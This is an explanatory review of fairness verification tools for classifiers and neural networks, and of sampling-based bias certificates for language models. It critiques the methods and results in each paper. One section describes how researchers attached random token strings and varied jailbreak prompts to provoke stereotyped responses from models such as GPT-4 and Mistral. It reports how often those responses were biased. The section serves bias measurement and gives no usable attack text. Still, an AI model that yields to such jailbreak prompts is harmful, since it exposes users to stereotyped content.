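Ghosh and colleagues prove that the fast search and the slow method give the same answer, but the proof holds only if both use the same probabilities. In a later version of the paper, they also timed a third method, which, judging by its name (cond), handles conditional probabilities. Its running time grew exponentially, like the slow method's. The fast search therefore suits classifiers that use protected attributes directly, and it can miss discrimination that works through other features.

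### Speed, sampling error and forty groups

Ghosh and colleagues compared running times on four data sets: firefighters' promotion exams (Ricci), Titanic passengers, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and the census income records on which FairSquare's test programs were trained (Adult). They trained a decision tree and a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, on each. The times are in seconds, with a limit of 900:

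| Data and classifier | Justicia | FairSquare | VeriFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci, tree | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Ricci, linear | 0.2 | over limit | 2.2 |
| Titanic, tree | 0.1 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| Titanic, linear | 0.9 | over limit | 0.8 |
| COMPAS, tree | 0.1 | 36.9 | 15.9 |
| COMPAS, linear | 0.2 | over limit | 11.3 |
| Adult, tree | 0.2 | over limit | 295.6 |
| Adult, linear | 1.0 | over limit | 61.1 |

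Justicia was the fastest in every case but one, often by a factor of 50 or more. This is partly because it solves a simpler problem. It starts from true-or-false variables and a table of probabilities, while the other two accept continuous features and arbitrary population programs.

Those probabilities come from data. In the experiments, Ghosh and colleagues trained each classifier on one part of a data set and calculated the feature frequencies on the rest. A different sample would have given slightly different frequencies, so they derive a bound on the error. For n protected attributes and m other features, the number of records needed is of the order of

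(n + ln(1/δ)) × ln m / ln ε₀

With that many records, the estimated selection rate is at most ε₀ times the true one, except with probability δ. The number of records needed grows linearly with n, even though the number of compound groups grows exponentially.

They then extend the bound from selection rates to the fairness measures, but this step has a gap. It relies on upper limits for both the highest and the lowest rate, and an estimate of the lowest rate can satisfy its upper limit while being low enough to distort the ratio and the difference. The claimed bound on the difference cannot hold in general. It limits the estimated difference to ε₀ times the true difference (2ε₀ in the later version), so if two groups had equal rates, their estimates would also have to be equal, which a finite sample can't ensure.

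Even the bound on a single rate covers only sampling error. It treats the product of the features' separate probabilities as the true rate, which assumes the features are independent. If they are correlated, that product is wrong, and more records will bring the estimate closer to it.

The same caution applies to the stability of Justicia's estimates. As the sample size varied, their standard deviation was 10 to 100 times lower than that of AIF360's estimates, which Ghosh and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. Assuming independence makes an estimate steadier because it requires only the frequency of each feature, not of every combination, but the estimate may still be wrong.

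Justicia tested compound groups in the Adult data, starting with the five race categories and adding sex and age to make 40 groups. The selection-rate ratio fell from about 0.9 to about 0.3. The paper concludes that people in a disadvantaged group face even more discrimination if they also belong to another disadvantaged group.

The experiment shows that Justicia can handle 40 groups, and that a test by race alone can look reassuring when a finer test doesn't. It is weaker evidence that disadvantages compound, because some fall in the ratio was almost inevitable. A group's selection rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so at least one subgroup's rate is at or below it and at least one is at or above it, which means that splitting a group can never raise the ratio.

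Small groups also produce extreme rates by chance. Suppose all 40 groups had a true selection rate of 25%, and an auditor counted outcomes for 50 people in each. The lowest and highest observed rates would typically be about 12% and 38%, a ratio of 0.3 with no real disparity. Ghosh and colleagues report neither the sizes of the 40 groups nor the uncertainty in the ratio, so it is unclear how much of the fall is real.

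### FVGM: adding up weights

Justicia handles linear classifiers slowly and assumes that features are independent within a group. *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) addresses both weaknesses with a new tool, FVGM, which works only on linear classifiers and treats them as sums instead of translating them into clauses.

Their worked example has four yes-or-no features, each worth 1 if true and 0 if false, and approves anyone for whom

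P + Q + R − S ≥ 2

P is the protected attribute. Q, R and S are true with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, independently of one another and of P.

To find the highest selection rate, FVGM sets P to 1, because its weight is positive. The remaining features then have to contribute at least 1. If Q is true, R − S must be at least 0, which fails only when R is false and S is true, so the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.85. If Q is false, R − S must be 1, which has probability 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. The selection rate is

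0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55

For the lowest rate, FVGM sets P to 0. Q and R must then be true and S false, so the rate is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.14. The selection-rate ratio is 0.25.

The method is fast because different combinations of features can leave the same problem to solve. An applicant with P who has Q but not R still needs at least 0 from S, and so does one who has R but not Q. FVGM solves that problem once, stores the answer (0.7) and reuses it, a technique called dynamic programming. Each problem depends only on which features remain and how much they still have to contribute. With 30 features and integer weights of up to 100, there are at most about 90,000 such problems, compared with about a billion combinations of features.

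FVGM doesn't need to search over the protected attributes here, because each one adds a fixed amount to the total. To find the most favoured group, it turns on the attributes with positive weights and turns off those with negative weights.

### Adding the correlations

FVGM represents dependence between features with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from some features to others. Each feature has a probability for every combination of values of the features that point to it. Ghosh and colleagues add one arrow to the example, from P to Q. Q now has probability 0.6 for people with P and 0.3 for people without it.

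The same calculation applies with the new probabilities. People with P have a selection rate of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.65. For people without P, the rate is 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.11. The ratio drops from 0.25 to 0.16, although the classifier hasn't changed, because P now raises an applicant's chance of selection both through its own weight and by making Q more likely.

The arrows make the problem harder because a protected attribute with a positive weight might make other valuable features less likely, so the sign of its weight no longer shows which value is better. FVGM therefore has to try every combination of the features in the network, and its running time grows exponentially with their number. The shortcut works only for features outside the network. As with Justicia, searching over many groups is fast only if the groups don't differ in their other features.

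Before FVGM can verify a real classifier, it also has to divide continuous features into at most ten intervals, multiply the weights by a number between 1 and 100, and round them to integers. Ghosh and colleagues choose the number of intervals and the multiplier by checking how closely the rounded classifier matches the original on held-out data. A larger multiplier reduces the rounding error but makes the stored table bigger. An automated search builds the network by looking for arrows that fit the data well, so the network may leave out real dependences.

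### The four verifiers compared

For the speed test, Ghosh and colleagues split each of five data sets in five ways and used 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the non-protected features, which made 100 problems. They ran the test with both logistic regression and support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier. Within the 900-second limit, FVGM solved all 100 problems, VeriFair more than 90, Justicia about 80 and FairSquare at most five. VeriFair was therefore more dependable than Justicia on linear classifiers, although Justicia had looked much faster in the earlier comparison. Justicia's bottleneck appears to be translating a long weighted sum into clauses.

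The accuracy test used artificial populations for which the exact ratio can be calculated. Each population had a protected attribute that split people into two equal groups, and up to four other features, which were normally distributed with different averages in the two groups. For support vector machines with five features, the exact ratio averaged 0.089 over 100 random populations. FVGM's average was 0.094, and the other three tools gave at least 0.233.

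Ignoring correlations among features cannot fully explain the other tools' errors, although Ghosh and colleagues give that as the reason. Their formula for the exact ratio treats the features as independent within each group, so the only correlations come from the difference between the groups. FairSquare and VeriFair can represent those correlations, and Justicia's slow method takes them into account. FairSquare's bounds are also sound, so they could not have excluded the exact ratio if FairSquare had been given the right population and classifier. As in the insurance test, the other tools may have received a simplified population. Justicia may also have erred by treating income intervals as independent, which allows a person's income to fall into two intervals or none instead of exactly one.

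The test is therefore good evidence that FVGM is accurate on small linear problems, and that ignoring correlations can make a very unfair classifier look half or a third as unfair as it is. It does not show that FairSquare and VeriFair are inaccurate.

Ghosh and colleagues also used both tools to check methods that alter training data to make a classifier fairer, and the tools sometimes gave opposite results on whether a method worked. They applied one such method, optimized pre-processing, to the Adult data to reduce the disparity between men and women. Justicia measured a drop in the equalized-odds gap for logistic regression from 0.30 to 0.06, while FVGM measured an increase of 0.03. On German credit records, reweighing the data raised the selection-rate ratio between the sexes from 0.27 to 0.46 according to Justicia but lowered it by 0.06 according to FVGM. The tools' different treatment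 of correlations is one possible cause, but the two papers may also have used different splits of the data or different linear classifiers.

### Faster proofs for neural networks

Neither Justicia nor FVGM can verify a neural network. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) returned to FairSquare's idea of dividing the population into boxes, but found a way to choose them that takes less computation. Their tool, PV, starts with one box containing every possible input and calculates bounds on the network's score within it. If the bounds show that everyone in the box gets the same decision, PV uses the box's probability to tighten its bounds on the selection rate, as FairSquare does. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the process on the pieces.

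PV uses only simple arithmetic, with no SMT solver, so a graphics processor can handle many boxes at once. In under a minute, it solved problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. Its bounds are certain, unlike VeriFair's. Boetius and colleagues prove that the method eventually settles every case except ties and similar borderline cases. They compared PV with FairSquare and with verifiers for other kinds of problem, but not with Justicia or FVGM.

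PV can handle some correlated features too. If the features follow a joint normal distribution, the user can write them as weighted sums of independent ones and add that calculation to the front of the network. PV then works with independent inputs, for which the probability of a box is easy to compute.

PV has no equivalent of Justicia's search over compound groups. Its property language can express the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest across any number of groups, but PV has to bound a separate probability for each one, so the work again doubles with every added yes-or-no attribute.

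## Proving that similar people get the same decision

The verifiers described so far all depend on a population model, but a proof of individual fairness over all inputs does not need one. It covers everyone whose features fall within the allowed ranges, including rare cases, and it still holds when the mix of applicants changes.

A proof of individual fairness also answers the question a rejected applicant is most likely to ask. A woman refused a loan can learn from it whether a man with her record would have got the loan, which she can't learn from equal selection rates. By this standard, even a small failure rate matters. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes a network trained on medical claims that passed the test for 99.1% of people in the test set, but for the other 393, the result depended on their sex.

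When the proof fails, the verifier can return a specific pair of similar people who get different decisions. People can see what is wrong with such a pair without accepting a population model or an 80% threshold. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) quotes a software developer who thought that a hundred concrete examples of a problem would make it much easier to get colleagues to accept and fix it.

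### What counts as alike

Of the two properties that verification papers call individual fairness, the attribute-change test is the narrower. If s is the protected attribute and x stands for all the other features, it requires that

f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every x, s and s′

The similarity test also lets the other features differ a little. Biswas and Rajan set a tolerance εᵢ for each feature and require that

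if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every other feature i, then f(x, s) = f(x′, s′)

With every tolerance at zero, this is the attribute-change test again.

If people up to five years apart in age count as similar, a yes-or-no classifier that passes the similarity test for every possible input cannot use age at all. A 30-year-old must get the same decision as an otherwise identical 35-year-old, who must get the same decision as a 40-year-old, and so on. This helps explain why Biswas and Rajan found violations in at least 21 of 25 networks, and proved none of the 25 fair, when they allowed small differences in one feature.

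Dwork and colleagues' original definition avoids the problem because it compares chances of approval, which can rise gradually with age. Several verification tools keep the yes-or-no decision and apply the similarity test only around particular people. Their results cover only those people and their near neighbours, and so again depend on which people are chosen. Only the attribute-change test gives a useful yes-or-no guarantee over all inputs.

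### Two copies of one network

A verifier can look for an unfair pair by running two copies of the network with the same ordinary features but different values of the protected attribute. An SMT solver then searches for values that make one copy approve and the other refuse. Any values it finds describe an unfair pair. If it proves that none exist, the network is fair in this sense.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* contains a network small enough to check by hand. It has a protected attribute a, which runs from 0 to 8 (age in decades, say), and one other feature b, which runs from −1 to 1. Two artificial neurons calculate

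h₁ = max(0, a + 6b) and h₂ = max(0, a − 6b)

and the network approves anyone whose score, 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, is at least zero. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 0 scores 0.2 and gets a yes. Changing a to 8 lowers the score to −0.6, so the answer becomes no, and these two applicants are a counterexample.

Now suppose that each neuron's weight is −0.05 instead of −0.1. The sum h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.2 and everyone gets a yes. The network is fair, but a verifier still has to prove it. An SMT solver would consider two cases for each neuron, active (its output is above zero) and inactive. With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ combinations, far too many to check for a network with even a hundred neurons.

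Bound propagation needs much less computation. It calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, one layer at a time. Here a + 6b and a − 6b both lie between −6 and 14, so each neuron's output is between 0 and 14. The outputs sum to at most 28, so the score is at least 1 − 0.05 × 28 = −0.4, which is inconclusive. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 14 only when b is 1 and h₂ only when b is −1, so both cannot reach 14 for the same applicant.

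Input partitioning solves this by cutting the range of b into slices. When b is between 0.5 and 1, h₁ is at most 14 and h₂ is at most 5, so the score is at least 0.05. When b is between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is at most 11 and h₂ is at most 8, so the score is again at least 0.05. The two slices below zero are mirror images of these, so four slices are enough to prove that the network is fair. The verifier must not cut the range of a, because the two people in a pair would then fall into different slices and it would never compare them.

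Narrow slices also let a verifier prune the network. If a were at most 2 and b at least 0.5 throughout a slice, a − 6b would be at most −1, so the neuron h₂ would always output zero. The verifier could delete h₂ without changing any decision in that slice, which would halve the number of cases left for a solver. In a large network, a verifier may be able to delete most of the neurons.

### Libra

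*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents Libra, a tool that combines these ideas and applies the attribute-change test. The paper's main example is a small network with four hidden neurons that approves or refuses credit based on the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled from 0 to 1.

Libra starts with all amounts and all ages and uses bound propagation to find which neurons are certain to be active or inactive. If more than two of the four neurons are still undetermined, it halves the range of amounts and repeats the analysis on each half. It stops halving when a slice is a quarter of the full range wide, and sets aside any slice that still has more than two undetermined neurons. In the example, it sets aside amounts above 0.75.

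For the other slices, Libra works backwards from each decision to find the applicants who receive it, then ignores their ages. If an amount appears among both the approvals and the refusals, age changes the decision for some people asking for that amount. Libra finds that the network is fair for amounts up to 0.54 and biased between 0.54 and 0.75. It can't classify amounts above 0.75 until the user allows it more neurons or narrower slices.

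This sort of partial answer is useful when a lender is allowed to consider a protected attribute in some cases. Urban and colleagues imagine a lender who may consider age only above a certain threshold. Libra can certify the model for the rest of the range, whereas deleting age from the inputs would also prevent the permitted use.

Libra's developers tested it on networks trained with German credit records. They built a data set in which age made no difference by copying the records from one age group to every other age. They added bias to a second version by giving bad credit ratings to some people aged 60 and over who asked for more than €1,000. For loans above that amount, Libra found age bias in a median of 6.7% of the input space for the networks trained on fair data, and 23.4% for those trained on biased data.

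The 6.7% is more surprising because the fair data contained no two records that differed only in age and had different outcomes, yet the networks learned to give different outcomes to some people who differed only in age. Libra is exact on the regions it analyses, so Urban and colleagues attribute the bias to training. Finding no such pairs in the data therefore doesn't show that a model trained on it is fair.

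Libra's reach depends on the size of the network and on how much of the input space it has to cover. The next table gives the highest share of each region that it finished analysing within 13 hours, for networks trained on census income records:

| Hidden neurons | All inputs | Aged up to 53.5 | Also white | Also in private employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 61% | 77% | 95% | 99% |
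| 320 | 24% | 46% | 88% | 98% |
| 1,280 | no result | no result | 83% | 99% |

The percentages include every region that Libra analysed, whether or not it turned out to be fair. In the networks with 320 or more neurons, nearly all of the coverage came from the quick first pass, which settles a slice only when everyone in it gets the same decision. The remaining slices include those that contain both approvals and refusals, where any unfair pairs must be, so 24% coverage is less reassuring than it appears.

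### Fairify

Biswas and Rajan wanted to verify networks that programmers had built for practical tasks, so they collected 16 from Kaggle, a website where people share machine-learning projects, and nine from earlier research. The 25 networks had 10 to 318 neurons each. In 30 hours, an SMT solver answered the plain two-copy question for only one of them.

The tool Fairify first divides the inputs into regions: 510 for the bank marketing data, 201 for German credit and 16,000 for the census records. In each region it uses bound propagation to find neurons that never become active. It then uses the solver to check the remaining neurons one at a time, and removes any proven inactive. In one region of a census network, this eliminated 86% of the neurons, and the solver found an unfair pair in about 21 seconds.

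If the solver still fails after 100 seconds, Fairify tries a riskier kind of pruning. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and removes neurons whose values always stayed well short of activating them. Such a neuron might still activate on an untested input, so the result applies only to the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the developer could deploy the pruned network instead of the original. This step produced an answer in about a fifth of the cases where Fairify tried it.

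With half an hour per network, Fairify found unfair pairs in 19 of the 25 networks. With an hour per network and smaller regions, it found them in three more. It left the other three undecided, so it did not prove any of the networks fair.

Refuting fairness is much easier than proving it, because one pair of similar people who get different decisions is enough. For a census network with 121 neurons, Fairify examined only 15 of the 16,000 regions before time ran out. It found violations in four, proved three fair and left eight unsettled. The violations prove the network unfair but give little indication of how widespread the problem is. By the same standard, one of the German credit networks counts as unfair even though it was fair to men and women in 199 of 201 regions.

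The pairs can be odd. Biswas and Rajan give an example from a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Both people are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week. Biswas and Rajan describe them as differing in race, but the numerical codes suggest that they differ in sex. If the codes follow the usual alphabetical order, both people are listed as "husband", although one is a woman, and each has a bachelor's degree according to one feature and a master's according to another.

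An employer could reasonably object that the person described in a counterexample will never apply. This objection affects only findings of unfairness, since a proof of fairness that covers impossible people also covers all real ones. The usual solution is to add domain constraints, which limit the inputs considered. Fairify limits each feature to the range found in the training data, which excludes a 900-year-old but not an impossible combination of ordinary values. An SMT solver can accept further rules, such as FairSquare's rule that a person's age can't be lower than their years of education.

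Some rules would weaken the test, however. Requiring every husband to be male would eliminate the odd pair, but it would also exempt husbands from the test, because no husband would have a female counterpart. The test should instead compare a husband with a wife, so relationship status has to change along with sex. A verifier can do this if the user specifies which features must change together.

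### How many people a violation affects

The population matters again when the question is how much unfairness there is. Libra computes its percentages as if all inputs were equally likely, although Urban and colleagues note that a user can supply a different distribution.

The choice between real people and random inputs can make a large difference to the result. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* measured how often changing only the protected attribute could alter a network's decision, both for the people in each data set and for random inputs. In the census data, a change of age could alter the decision for 21.6% of the real people but only 3.7% of the random ones. In the bank data, the rate was higher for random clients (6.7%) than for real ones (1.1%).

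*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, built on an existing neural-network verifier, that measures unfairness around actual records. For each of 100 people drawn at random from a data set, the tool calculates every output the network can produce when the protected attribute changes and the numerical features vary by up to ε. The score is the percentage of these people for whom the tool proves that the decision stays the same. The calculation is exact, but in the worst case the amount of computation doubles with every extra neuron.

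They tested nine networks with between 11 and 202 neurons. When only the protected attribute changed, the scores were 87% to 89% for the census networks, 74% to 77% for German credit and 84% to 89% for bank marketing. Each test of 100 people took less than a second. (The paper calls this test counterfactual fairness, but it is not the property that Kusner and colleagues defined under that name.)

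The failure rates are suspiciously high. About a quarter of people failed on German credit, where the repair paper found that changing sex altered the decision for 2.6%. The failure rates are also close to the networks' ordinary error rates on that data, 24% to 26%. FairNNV may be comparing the outputs with the correct answers, as robustness tests often do, which would count ordinary mistakes as unfairness. The paper's definition of the score doesn't include this comparison.

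Tumlin and colleagues then retrained the three census networks with adversarial debiasing. This method trains a second network to predict each person's sex from the first network's output, and penalises the first network when the prediction is right. The group measures improved. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's rose by 0.05 to 0.15, and the gap in true positive rates shrank by a similar amount. But the debiased networks generally had lower FairNNV scores than the originals when other features could vary as well.

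Tumlin and colleagues suggest that debiasing works for the kinds of people who are common in the training data but fails for some others. A simpler possible explanation is that these networks take sex as an input, so they can raise women's selection rate by treating a woman more favourably than a man with the same record, as FairSquare's two adjusted programs did. A network that does this will score better on group fairness measures and worse on individual ones.

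Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points, so a rise in ordinary errors would not explain the lower scores. The experiment is good evidence that debiasing can make individual fairness worse, but weak evidence about how often it does, because it covered only three networks and one debiasing method, and a score based on 100 people can easily be off by several points.

### Training a network to be fair from the start

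Fairify certified none of 25 trained networks, which suggests building fairness in during training. Zhang and Sun start with a network that is provably fair because it has hardly learned anything, then train it using a method meant to keep it fair.

Their method borrows randomised response, a survey technique in which people give a false answer to a sensitive question with a known probability. During training, the algorithm keeps each person's true protected attribute with probability

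e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it with another value at random. With two values and γ = 0, the probability is one half, so the attribute is pure noise and the network can learn nothing from it. A larger γ preserves more of the information. The method looks for a γ at which, on average, the updates to the network do not favour one group over another.

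The researchers used the method to train networks with 124 hidden neurons on six data sets. In nine tests, each with a different combination of data set and protected attribute, changing the attribute did not alter the decision for anyone in the test set. With ordinary training, the decision stayed the same for between 26% and 97% of people. Average accuracy dropped only from 80.8% to 80.2%, although on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on the census data took 2% longer than ordinary training. The method also ran on a network with about 8.4 million parameters, which reached 84.9% accuracy.

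The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The theorem shows only that an update is expected to preserve fairness, so individual updates can break it, and part of the argument relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small updates. Zhang and Sun ran Fairify on the six starting networks and proved all of them fair. The starting network for the census data was about 75% accurate, roughly what it would score by always predicting a low income. Zhang and Sun did not run a verifier on the trained networks, arguing that the theorem made it unnecessary.

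They also exaggerate the contrast with earlier networks in one case. They report that Fairify found 15 unfair regions in a census network, but it proved those regions fair and found no violations.

A network whose decisions never depend on the protected attribute behaves exactly like one that never received it, so an employer could get the same guarantee by deleting the attribute before training, with no proof needed. Zhang and Sun do not compare their method with a network trained without the attribute, so their experiments don't show what the method adds. Verification is more clearly useful when an existing network takes the attribute as an input, or when the attribute may legitimately matter in some cases.

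### Repairing a network that fails

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, published in May 2026, presents ProF, a tool that repairs an already trained network by changing it until it is provably fair around a chosen set of people.

ProF first retrains the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar values in the last hidden layer, using bound propagation to measure how far apart those values could be. It then calculates the smallest change to the final layer that puts everyone similar to a given person on the same side of the cut-off. For each person, an optimisation program determines whether that side is yes or no.

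In the small network above, the original weights of −0.1 are unfair. With the loose bound of 28 on h₁ + h₂, a repair would have to bring both weights to about −0.036. ProF keeps track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same a and b, which lowers the bound to 19.6, so weights of about −0.051 are enough. Tighter bounds mean smaller repairs, and smaller repairs do less damage to accuracy. (Here the repaired network approves everyone, but in a larger network the neighbourhood of one person is only a tiny part of the input space.)

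The experiments used networks from earlier verification papers, including *Fairify*, and repaired each network around the data points of 100 people. Before repair, an average of nine of the 100 people could get a different decision because of a protected attribute. ProF reduced this number to zero in every test, while the three competing methods left it at about three. Repair took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

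The proof covers only those 100 people and the people similar to them. For everyone else, the evidence comes from testing, and it is encouraging. Across whole data sets, the average share of people with a possible unfair counterpart fell from 10.6% to 0.4%. Four programs that search for unfair pairs found, on average, between 5% and 16% as many as before. The results were worse than average for race in the census data, where one program still found 74% as many.

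ProF can in principle handle larger networks, because the number of yes-or-no choices in its optimisation depends on how many people's decisions it repairs, not on the size of the network. The certified-training experiments have already used networks with millions of parameters, but they rely on a theorem about expected updates instead of a verifier's proof.

### Proxies and the choice of measure

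Like the hiring program that does not use applicants' sex, a lender that refuses everyone in certain postcodes passes the attribute-change test for race, even if nearly all the residents are black. Urban and colleagues describe their test as stronger than statistical parity because it applies to every pair of people, but it is stronger only if the groups have the same distribution of other features.

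Their answer to the proxy problem is that the user can mark the proxy as sensitive too. In their credit example, a network that receives an applicant's postcode instead of age might refuse large loans in areas where older people live. Libra finds this bias if the user marks the postcode as sensitive. This works when someone suspects a particular proxy and thinks it should never affect the decision.

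This kind of proof works less well for features that carry both legitimate information and information about group membership. Urban and colleagues ran Libra on networks that predict reoffending, with the number of previous offences as the sensitive feature. Libra found bias in a median of 18% of the relevant inputs, even for networks trained on data with no racial bias. They call this bias intended, since one would expect the risk of reoffending to vary with a person's record. But if police arrest one group more readily than another, a criminal record is also a proxy for group membership. People have to decide whether the effect is justified, because Libra can only show that it exists.

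The similarity test's tolerances raise the same issue. For the census data, *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* treats people as similar if their working weeks differ by no more than an hour. For the German credit data, the loan amounts must lie within an interval of 100. The paper presents these as practical definitions but doesn't justify the numbers.

The choice of tolerance has moral consequences. Suppose a woman has ten years' experience and a man has twelve, and the difference is the time she spent at home with young children. If the tolerance for experience is one year, an employer can hire him and reject her without violating the property. If it is two years, the same decisions violate the property, although the mathematics is equally sound in both cases.

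Defenders of individual fairness can reply that every hiring policy already makes such comparisons, and that a written tolerance at least gives people something to dispute. They can also test several tolerances, as Tumlin and colleagues did with five values of ε. A proof for a wide tolerance also covers every narrower one, so people who disagree about the number may still accept the same certificate. They would still have to agree on which features to compare, and a wider tolerance on experience does not help an applicant whose postcode counts against her.

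## Statistical certificates and monitoring for language models and deployed systems

Language models are far too large for the verifiers described so far. Exact verification struggles with networks of a few thousand neurons, and even small language models have billions of parameters. There are also too many possible prompts to check each one. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate that the number of possible prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about 10,000 digits. They add that existing neural-network certifiers lose too much precision on large models to reach a conclusion, and need access to a model's internals, which the owners of closed models such as GPT-4 do not provide.

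With so many possible prompts, some will always lead a language model to produce a biased response. It is therefore more useful to estimate by sampling how often this happens than to prove whether it ever does.

Sampling also helps with ordinary classifiers when the population changes. A tool that counts real decisions doesn't assume a population model, so it can detect the kind of shift that made the hiring program in the first example fail despite its certificate. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, point out that static methods also need a model of the system, which may not be available. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, add that a system's own decisions can affect who comes to it later, which a single check before deployment cannot account for.

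### A certificate from fifty samples

Chaudhary and colleagues built LLMCert-B, a tool that only needs to send prompts to a model and read the responses. It starts with prompts that differ only in a demographic detail, which might ask the model to complete a sentence about someone's profession, once for a man and once for a woman. The tool puts the same random prefix in front of both prompts and collects the two responses, which a separate bias detector labels as a biased or unbiased pair. After repeating this with new prefixes, LLMCert-B reports a confidence interval for the probability that a random prefix gives an unbiased pair.

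If all n pairs are unbiased, the interval runs up to 1, and at 95% confidence its lower limit is the value of p for which

pⁿ = 0.025

If all n = 50 pairs are unbiased, the lower limit p is 0.93, so the best certificate that 50 samples can give is "between 93% and 100% unbiased". If 45 are unbiased, the interval is 78% to 97%. Raising the lower limit to 99% would take about 370 pairs, all unbiased, and raising it to 99.9% would take about 3,700.

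The researchers used three kinds of prefix: a string of 100 random tokens, a random variation on known jailbreaks (instructions written to get round a model's safety training), and a jailbreak with small random changes to its numerical representation inside the model. The third kind is possible only for open models. They tested 250 pairs of prompts that differed in gender and 48 that differed in race, with 50 samples for each certificate.

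These are the results for gender with some of the models, all of which newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Unbiased with no prefix | Unbiased with one fixed jailbreak | Average certificate, jailbreak variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 41% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

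GPT-4's results are the best argument for sampling from a distribution instead of running a fixed test. The fixed jailbreak had almost no effect on the model, but variations on it did affect the model.

The ranges in the last column average the limits of 250 certificates. They make the results look less certain than they are, because the certificates together use 12,500 samples, enough to estimate a model's average rate to within about one percentage point. Individual certificates are less dependable, since at 95% confidence about a dozen in every 250 could miss the true value.

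### What the detector misses

A certificate applies only to the distribution its prompts were drawn from. Without a prefix, every model in the table gave unbiased responses more than 99% of the time, so the low figures reflect attempts to provoke bias. A company using a model to answer customers needs a distribution that resembles its customers' questions, and Chaudhary and colleagues recommend that developers supply their own. Their certificates also cover stereotypes in generated text, not selection rates when an employer uses the same model to screen applicants.

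The result also depends on the detector. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their gender detector with human judges. The judges agreed with 93% of its flags, but the detector missed half of the pairs they considered biased. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the true rates of unbiased responses are lower than their certificates suggest. If the detector misses half of all biased pairs, even a score of 50 out of 50 is compatible with bias in one pair in seven.

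The race detector has a different weakness. It looks for phrases such as "I agree" in responses to a stereotype and reports bias if the model agrees with the stereotype about one group but not another. It therefore counts a model as unbiased if the model agrees with an insulting statement about both black and white people, or refuses to answer. Such refusals explain some of the good results for GPT-4, Claude and Llama.

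A better detector would not require new statistics. *Lumos* (2025), a later framework for certifying systems built on language models, includes the same kind of test, with the detector as an external judge. But any judge has to decide which differences matter. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that two responses can give the same advice in different words, or both read well but differ in tone and in what they assume about the person. Sometimes the answers should differ. Chaudhary and colleagues exclude prompts where a person's sex may be relevant, such as a question about preparing to become a parent, and Demir and colleagues worked with domain experts on a policy for labelling such cases.

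Demir and colleagues also found that standard reinforcement learning, a common last stage of training, improved a model's responses overall but widened the gaps in quality between demographic groups. A certificate issued before such training may no longer hold afterward.

### Bias or noise

Two responses can differ even if the demographic detail has no effect, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model has probability q of agreeing with a stereotype, whichever group the prompt mentions. The race detector will find a difference between two responses with probability 2q(1 − q), and among three responses with probability 3q(1 − q). If q is one half, the model will appear biased in 50% of tests with two groups and 75% of tests with three.

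This may have affected one of Chaudhary and colleagues' experiments. When they added Asian people as a third group, the average certified range for Mistral's rate of unbiased responses to numerically altered jailbreaks fell from 46–73% to 20–46%. They attribute the drop partly to the detector, which finds bias more readily with three groups. By the formulas above, chance alone would turn a rate of 60% into 40%, so the drop is not good evidence that the model treats a third group worse.

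Models are also sensitive to changes in wording that have nothing to do with demographics. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence without changing the gender changed it 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so most of the apparent gender effect could be sensitivity to wording.

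They then repeated an earlier study of medical triage on two Llama models, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed about the same number of tokens. Only five of 120 tests were significant, and all five involved more expressive language, not gender. Controlling for random word choice alone was not enough, since 12 of the 14 effects larger than the model's own random variation disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases. On a benchmark of high-stakes decisions such as loan approvals, none of 14 comparisons by gender, race or age showed an effect distinguishable from that of paraphrasing.

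These results do not show that the models are unbiased. A paraphrase of a medical case may change its meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict, and the triage study had only 100 cases. The same approach did find bias when a model had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the subject female reduced the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would lower a 50% probability to 38%. Few answers changed because the model was nearly always very confident, so a test that only counted changed answers would have detected little bias.

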